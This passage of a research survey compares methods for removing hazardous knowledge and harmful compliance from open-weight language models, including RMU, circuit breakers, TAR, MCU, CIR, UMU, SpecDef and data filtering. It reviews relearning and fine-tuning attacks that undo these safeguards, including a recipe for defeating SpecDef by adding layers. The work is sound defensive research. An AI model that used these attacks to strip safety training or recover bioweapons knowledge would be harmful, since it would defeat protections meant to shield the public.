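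Scores on the institute's private test of dual-use biology correlated with WMDP scores at 0.64, so a model that recovers its WMDP score has probably regained some other hazardous knowledge too, though not in exact proportion. These results all come from versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, and other models may behave differently.

### Relearning a memorised book

RMU did much worse in a test with a different kind of knowledge. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter books, made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on 100 samples from the forget set, a quarter of the largest set they used for relearning.

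The PRISM paper measured how closely the model reproduced passages from the books and how well it answered questions about them, both on a scale from 0 to 100. It compared RMU and RMU+LAT with PRISM, which tries to make forgetting survive small changes to the weights and activations. It also tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the text to be forgotten less likely than it was under the original model.

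| Method | Passages, before relearning | Passages, 50 steps | Passages, 100 steps | Questions, before relearning | Questions, 50 steps | Questions, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.4 | 91.9 | 97.0 | 10.9 | 47.8 | 53.2 |
| RMU+LAT | 1.0 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 6.0 | 49.3 | 47.5 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 3.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| PRISM | 0.0 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |

Fifty steps of relearning almost completely reversed RMU and RMU+LAT. Yan and colleagues think further training quickly overwrites the random disturbance that RMU adds to the activations. The attack used only a fraction of the books' text, so the model can't have learned most of the test passages during the attack unless they were concentrated in the 100 samples.

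RMU had also damaged knowledge that it was supposed to leave alone. On questions about the retain set, the unlearned model scored only 14.9, and retraining on the forgotten books raised this to 66.4. RMU had probably disrupted the model's processing in general and retraining repaired it, since passages from the novels are unlikely to have taught the model so much about other material.

Such a low score also makes this a poor example of RMU, and the researchers had an interest in their own method's success. RMU+LAT is a fairer comparison because it scored 46.4 on the retain set before the attack, close to PRISM's 49.6. The attack reversed its unlearning just as thoroughly.

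A model can score low after 50 steps because it can hardly answer anything, rather than because it resists relearning. The NPO model got none of the book questions right at that point, but its score on the retain set had also dropped to 6.0. PRISM still scored 38.9 on the retain set, which makes its resistance more credible. After another 50 steps, however, it answered the book questions slightly better than the NPO model did, so PRISM seems to have delayed the return of this knowledge without preventing it.

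RMU was the most resistant of the usable methods in one study and among the least resistant in the other. The studies used different models, attack data and kinds of knowledge, so a ranking of methods from one may not hold in the other. In the book study, the model had memorised long passages during fine-tuning, and the attacker had samples of the same text. In the WMDP study, the model had learned from many sources during pretraining, and the attacker had papers on related subjects.

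### Retraining a model to comply

Zou and colleagues built RR mainly to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, so one should also test whether retraining makes the model comply again. Che and colleagues tested this on nine publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B, including the RR model. They fine-tuned the models on 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests, for at most 16 steps. None of the safety-trained models reliably resisted tampering. In eight of the nine cases, fine-tuning increased compliance more than the best of five prompt attacks did. The exception was a model that its developer had trained to comply with everything.

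In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including the released RR model and CRL, the version that Simko and colleagues trained with a triplet loss. Simko is also a co-author of the benchmark.

The evaluation used nine attacks. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless books, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. Three fine-tuned it on harmful questions and answers, which were in French for one of the attacks. Three more trained it to comply with requests framed in a particular way. The ninth left the weights unchanged and optimised vectors in the model's input.

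For each model and each fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024). The attack on input vectors ran with fixed settings instead because it takes seven to eight times as much computation. The researchers picked the most harmful result among the models that had lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies but is of little use. One model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimized only for harmfulness.

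Under its most successful attack, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which measures harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the worst case, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 0.88 on StrongREJECT, CRL scored 0.87, and the RR model scored above 0.74. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the undefended model and CRL both scored 0.85. Under these attacks, the undefended model refused 10% of the time, and the RR model refused about as rarely. StrongREJECT scores answers partly on how specific and convincing they are, so gibberish would not have scored this high. Retraining had evidently stopped the rerouted model from breaking down into nonsense, the behavior that normally protects it.

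CRL offered some protection against fine-tuning that makes a model harmful by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless books, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The released TAR model lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before the attacks it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues also trained several models with CRL themselves. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B and for Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's, so a flaw in the released weights probably does not explain the result. CRL's developers designed it to resist attacks that use prompts or altered input vectors, so the benchmark tests it outside its intended use.

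#### Compliance and knowledge

Restoring compliance differs from restoring knowledge. The attacker in this benchmark trained models on 1,350 harmful answers, which teach compliance directly, so she doesn't need to recover anything the defence suppressed. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, those that had never had chat or safety training ended up about as harmful after the attacks as those that had, with all worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

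RR and CRL failed this test, so they don't stop an attacker from teaching the model to comply. Their failure doesn't show whether the old harmful states were still in the weights, because a model that had lost them might have learned to comply just as quickly.

Bioweapons knowledge is harder to restore this way. A few hundred examples can teach a model to answer every question, but they can't teach it facts missing from those examples. The single update on harmless papers is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than a rise in harmfulness after 1,024 steps. Hossain and colleagues point out that their tools could also test models meant to lack knowledge of a subject, but they tested only refusal.

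Testing whether a model lacks knowledge requires a different measure, because StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers even if the facts are wrong. If someone erased virology from a model and an attacker then trained it to comply, it might confidently give useless instructions and still score highly. Finding out whether the attacker had gained anything would also require checking the answers against facts that were not in the training data.

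## Can a different objective make the removal last?

Most of the methods that relearning undid were never trained to withstand it, but some newer ones are. One group changes parts of the activations that retraining is slow to restore, while others simulate the attack during training or rebuild the weights after unlearning. Sceptics object that the attacker acts last and can adapt to any of these defences.

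### Which parts of the activations come back

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation of why knowledge returns so easily. The researchers collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest.

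They then unlearned the material, retrained the model and measured how far each component moved back. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations originally, after unlearning and after relearning, the recovery ratio along component $v_k$ is

$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

If unlearning lowers a component from 10 to 2 and retraining raises it to 9.5, retraining has reversed 7.5/8 of the change, or 94%. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed the minor components only slightly, and retraining reversed a smaller share of that change.

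A simplified mathematical model predicts this pattern. It treats the activations as a linear function of the weights and assumes that the attacker's texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. After $T$ steps of relearning, recovery along a component with variance $\sigma_k^2$ is then roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose an attack lasts long enough to recover 95% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it recovers only 3%.

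This formula predicts only a delay, because 100 times as many steps would recover 95% of the minor component too. The paper's second argument is that minor components encode details of individual texts, and that the training signals for those details cancel out when an attacker trains on batches of other texts. If that is right, even unlimited training on related material would not restore the details. But the argument assumes that texts on the same topic share almost nothing along the minor components, and the linear model behind the formula holds only for small changes to the weights.

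#### MCU and CIR

Minor component unlearning (MCU) acts on this by removing the average activation's direction and the top few components from each activation before computing the forget loss. Suppose an original activation is (8, 1) and the first number belongs to a dominant component. A loss that trains the new activation to be at a right angle to the original pushes eight times as hard on the first number as on the second. MCU removes the first number, so the loss acts only on the second.

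Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang had proposed a related idea, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), in 2025. They reasoned that unlearning disrupts representations shared with other text, and that fine-tuning on almost anything can repair this damage. CIR removes the dominant components from the unlearning gradient before each weight update, whereas MCU removes them from the loss, so the two can be combined.

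The MCU experiments combined each technique with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss by Sondej and Yang. MLP Breaking pushes the feed-forward blocks' outputs to be at right angles to their original values, much as RR does with whole activations. The researchers then ran Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the rest. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after retraining. Years is Deeb and Roger's set of dated events.

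| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
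| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With both techniques, MLP Breaking scored 26.4% on WMDP-Bio after the attack, barely above guessing. It also preserved most of the model's general ability, scoring 64.5% on MMLU compared with 65.1% for the original model. No earlier method in this report allowed so little of the harmful knowledge to be recovered while reducing general ability so little.

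MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. On its own, it lowered the score after the attack by less than four points in five of the six comparisons. CIR alone lowered it by 12 to 29 points with MLP Breaking, and adding MCU lowered it by another three to nine points. CIR also prevented most of the damage to general ability. On WMDP-Bio, the MMLU score was 45.5% with plain RMU and 63.7% when CIR was added.

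A further experiment supports the claim that the dominant components matter. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions instead raised the score after the attack from MCU's 31.6% to 37.6% on WMDP-Cyber, and from 26.4% to 29.7% on WMDP-Bio. But the method is sensitive to its details. On WMDP-Bio, removing two directions instead of eight raised the score to 36.7%, and leaving the average activation in place raised it to 35.4%. Both results are worse than CIR without MCU.

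The held-out set is also small, with at most 157 questions for all of WMDP in Deeb and Roger's version, so a gap of three or four points could be due to chance. The formula predicts that minor components recover slowly, so a much longer attack would be the most informative test.

### Training against a simulated attacker

A defender can also rehearse the attack before release. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form of this approach as

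$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\mathrm{SimAttack}(\theta;\,\mathcal D_h)$$

The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. The second penalises the weights $\theta'$ that a simulated attack using harmful data $\mathcal D_h$ would produce, if the attack works.

TAR is the best-known method of this kind. It starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as unlearning. It repeatedly runs a short fine-tuning attack on all the weights and computes a penalty at several points during each attack. The penalty is lowest when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about the next token, for hazardous knowledge, or still prefers to refuse, for harmful requests. Training then adjusts the weights the attack started from, so that the next attack should achieve less.

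TAR resisted tampering best in Che and colleagues' comparison, but it badly damaged the model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* measures how long that resistance lasts. Rosati and his co-authors counted the steps needed to retrain several models until they answered more than 60% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

| Model | Steps at learning rate $10^{-5}$ | Steps at $3\times10^{-5}$ |
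|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 66 | 66 |

TAR took 66 steps, two to three times as many as the other defended models, but that is still a short attack. The absolute scores warrant some caution because the unaltered model started at only 48.2%, far below the roughly 70% in other studies of similar models, and passed 60% almost at once. Part of every rise in this experiment probably comes from the models getting used to the test.

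Latent adversarial training, or LAT, simulates the attacker with less compute. For each training text, it searches for a small change to the activations that would bring the unwanted behaviour back, then trains the weights to resist that change. The hope is that the model will also resist the disturbance that fine-tuning causes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied LAT to language models in 2024. In Che and colleagues' comparison, models trained with RMU+LAT recovered more of what had been removed than models trained with RMU alone. A long fine-tuning run can move activations much further than the small changes used in LAT.

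Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies the same idea to the weights by training a model so that the unlearning persists when its weights change slightly. In the MCU experiments, its benefit was small and inconsistent.

### Resisting one kind of learning without resisting all of it

Training against a simulated attack can reward a model for becoming bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, point out that such a model will also relearn little of what was removed. (This is a different team from the one behind WMDP and RMU.) TAR checks that the model keeps its abilities before the simulated update, but it doesn't check whether the updated model has learned normally.

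They trace part of the problem to the model used for comparison. Suppose an ordinary update would raise the probability of a correct, harmless answer from 0.6 to 0.8. If the defence requires the updated model to match its earlier predictions, it penalises the rise and pulls the probability back to 0.6. Over many steps, this trains the model to resist learning.

Their method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), gives the comparison model the same update. It begins with a model that has already been through RMU or another unlearning method, and keeps a frozen copy as a teacher. In each round, a temporary LoRA adapter relearns the forgotten answers on a copy of the defended model, and the method records the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta_k$, after several numbers of steps $k$. It adds $\Delta_k$ to both the defended model and the teacher, then trains a second adapter $\phi$ to minimise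 the average over $k$ of

$$\mathcal L_F(\theta_\phi+\Delta_k)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x_R}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0+\Delta_k}\,\Vert\,P_{\theta_\phi+\Delta_k}\big)$$

$\theta_0$ is the teacher, $\theta_\phi$ is the defended model and $\mathcal L_F$ is the forget loss of the original unlearning method. The second term compares the two models' predictions on harmless text after both have received the update. In the example, both now assign 0.8 to the correct answer, so the loss penalises only changes that the defence causes. Finally, short trials on a news-classification task help choose which saved version to release.

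Li and colleagues tested UMU on TOFU, which covers invented authors, and on FaithUn, which covers facts about real people that models learned in pretraining. The attacker retrained each model on a tenth of the available forgotten material, and the researchers tested it on the rest. They unlearned only 40 questions on TOFU, so the attacker retrained on at most four. The TOFU score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the FaithUn score is multiple-choice accuracy. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B.

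| Data and unlearning method | Forgotten material after the attack (%), without → with UMU | News classification after training (%), without → with UMU |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, gradient difference | 45.4 → 25.0 | 82.0 → 85.2 |
| TOFU, RMU | 88.0 → 52.3 | 79.7 → 84.0 |
| FaithUn, gradient difference | 48.1 → 11.1 | 80.9 → 84.8 |
| FaithUn, RMU | 52.6 → 15.8 | 78.1 → 83.2 |

UMU lowered recovery by an average of 28.8 points across three unlearning methods, both datasets and two models. It lowered recovery by only three to four points when added to NPO, where recovery was already low.

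An ablation supports the argument about the comparison model. On TOFU with gradient difference, the version with the earlier, unmatched teacher recovered 23.9% after relearning, about the same as full UMU, so a relearning test alone would not have distinguished the two. But after training on news classification, the version with the unmatched teacher scored only 78.9%, below both full UMU (85.2%) and the model without any added defence (82.0%).

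The results are weaker evidence about whether the knowledge is gone. On FaithUn, the unlearned models scored 0% before the attack, although the benchmark counts 33%, the score expected from guessing, as forgotten. A model that scores below guessing either fails to give a valid answer or still recognises the right one well enough to avoid it. Some UMU models stayed far below 33% even after retraining, which looks more like durable suppression than ignorance. TOFU has a different weakness. Models learn its facts in a short round of fine-tuning, so the facts may be unusually easy to remove, as Deeb and Roger suspect.

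UMU also needs a separate rehearsal for each unlearned model, and its rehearsals use LoRA. Li and colleagues tested attacks on all the weights only with the smaller Llama model on TOFU, and leave attacks tailored to the defence for later work.

#### Copying behaviour into new weights

Distillation replaces the weights instead of protecting them, by training one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output. Bruce Lee and colleagues used it for unlearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), after an experiment that bears on all the methods above. They trained a model that knew the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. Even with this ideal target, a little fine-tuning brought the old abilities back. Matching the right outputs is evidently not enough when training starts from the old weights.

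A randomly initialised student trained on the outputs of an unlearned teacher model learned the teacher's behaviour but not its hidden abilities. The student has no old knowledge to restore, and the teacher no longer displays the knowledge it was trained to suppress. If the teacher still reveals some of that knowledge, the student can learn it.

Training a student from scratch takes almost as much computation as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise called UNDO, which partly overwrites the unlearned model's weights with noise and then repairs the model by distillation. Adding more noise makes the unlearning more robust, but the repair then takes more computation. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. But even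 60% of the computation for retraining is far more than circuit breakers require.

### Defences under longer training

Zloczower and colleagues argue that defences against harmful fine-tuning share a basic weakness, which is that defenders plan only for a limited attack. They classify fifteen defences, including TAR and RepNoise, by what each protects against. Some keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or activations, or after a short simulated attack, as TAR does. Others try to make the model self-destruct, so that harmful training also ruins its general ability.

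To test this, the researchers applied six of the fifteen defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attack trained a LoRA adapter on 9,000 harmful answers for three passes, 3,375 steps in all, at one of three learning rates. The researchers measured general ability and harmfulness (scored with StrongREJECT) at 21 points in each of the resulting 72 defended runs.

Every defended model was more harmful at the end of its run than at release, by 0.37 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, practically the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

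All 72 runs were reported as failures, but any increase in harmfulness counted as a failure, and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, trains the model to stay safe when its weights change slightly. It kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model scored 42.5% on a short test of general ability before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. Self-destruction sometimes partly worked. With a defence called CTRAP, harmful training raised Zephyr's harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52 but lowered its general ability from 57.4% to 50.1%, a loss most attackers would accept.

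The curves also fit the idea of erosion less well than the paper's title suggests. In most runs, the defences failed early rather than holding for a while and then wearing out. Harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

This experiment doesn't prove that every defence must fail. Each run used one random seed, and all used the same dataset. The six defences do not include TAR or RepNoise, and the tests measured whether the models would write harmful answers rather than their knowledge. The results therefore don't show that longer training would recover erased knowledge from a model trained with CIR and MCU, though they are a good reason to test it.

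### A limit on slowing the attacker down

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tries to establish a more general limit. Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, is its first author. The analysis covers defences that work by making harmful training slow, and starts from a standard result about optimisation. On a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

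$$k\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

$L$ bounds how sharply the loss curves, and $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$ is the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants. If $L$ is 100 times larger, the guarantee requires about ten times as many steps, and if the distance doubles, it requires twice as many.

The paper dismisses distance as a defence, because a pretrained model's weights are usually already close to those that fine-tuning would reach, and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. The remaining option is to raise the curvature, so the researchers built SpecDef, a method that makes some weights much larger and adds layers that cancel the effect.

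If a network only multiplies its input by 6, SpecDef might make it multiply by 6,000 and then by 0.001 instead. The output is the same, but raising the second weight by 0.001 now doubles the output. An attacker must therefore take extremely small steps to avoid breaking the model.

SpecDef worked against ordinary training. On a Llama model unlearned with ELM, scaling by 10,000 made the attack break the model at all five learning rates tested. The scaling itself changed scores on standard benchmarks by no more than about a point. However, the defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Smaller scaling can speed up the attack, because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable.

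The paper then shows how to defeat it. Its first theorem states that, in a feed-forward network with bounded inputs and activation functions that don't stretch their inputs much, a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. Its second states that an attacker can undo such a change by adding layers and spreading the scaling across them. If the largest scaling factor in a network is $M$, adding at most $k-1$ layers for each original one reduces it to $M^{1/k}$. With $k=3$, for example, a factor of one million becomes three factors of 100.

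Scaling therefore gives the defender very little protection. In an experiment with one scaled layer, two extra layers were enough to overcome a scaling factor of a million, and three overcame a factor of a billion. In a small model with every layer scaled, the attack raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded attacker.

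The theorems cover only defences that slow training through curvature and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so they do not prove that removing knowledge from a model is impossible. If MCU works only because minor components recover slowly, a similar attack might speed up their recovery. If MCU works because the attacker's data contains no signal for rebuilding those components, the theorems don't apply. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations.

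The case against distance is also incomplete, because it is based on models whose pretraining has already brought them close to the weights an attacker wants. A model that never learned the subject may start much further away. Rosati and his co-authors exclude attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch, so in their setting a large enough distance could still be a defence.

### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

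In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about such threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By comparison, Che and colleagues' single update on harmless biology papers used at most about 33,000 tokens. The filtered models resisted the attacks substantially, and the researchers report that filtering outperformed existing defences applied after pretraining, including circuit breaking, by more than a factor of ten. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

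We would expect this if relearning mostly restores knowledge that is still in the weights, since a filtered model has little to restore.

Rosati and his co-authors found a smaller advantage when they included a filtered model in their relearning test. At the lower of the two learning rates in the table above, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. At the higher one, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, which is about twice as long as TAR lasted but far short of 10,000 steps. The filtered model had started at 40.8%, well above guessing, so it already had some relevant knowledge or could rule out wrong options. So a filtered model's resistance also depends on the attacker's data and settings, and on the score that counts as success.

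Only a developer who is about to pretrain a model can filter its training data, and the filter has to identify the hazardous documents. Filtering also does little to prevent harm that needs no special knowledge, such as writing threatening letters. Rerouting addresses this kind of harm more directly.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using what it reads after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by giving some protection here, because it acts on the model's internal states whether the information comes from the weights or from the prompt. But no defence they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the missing documents.
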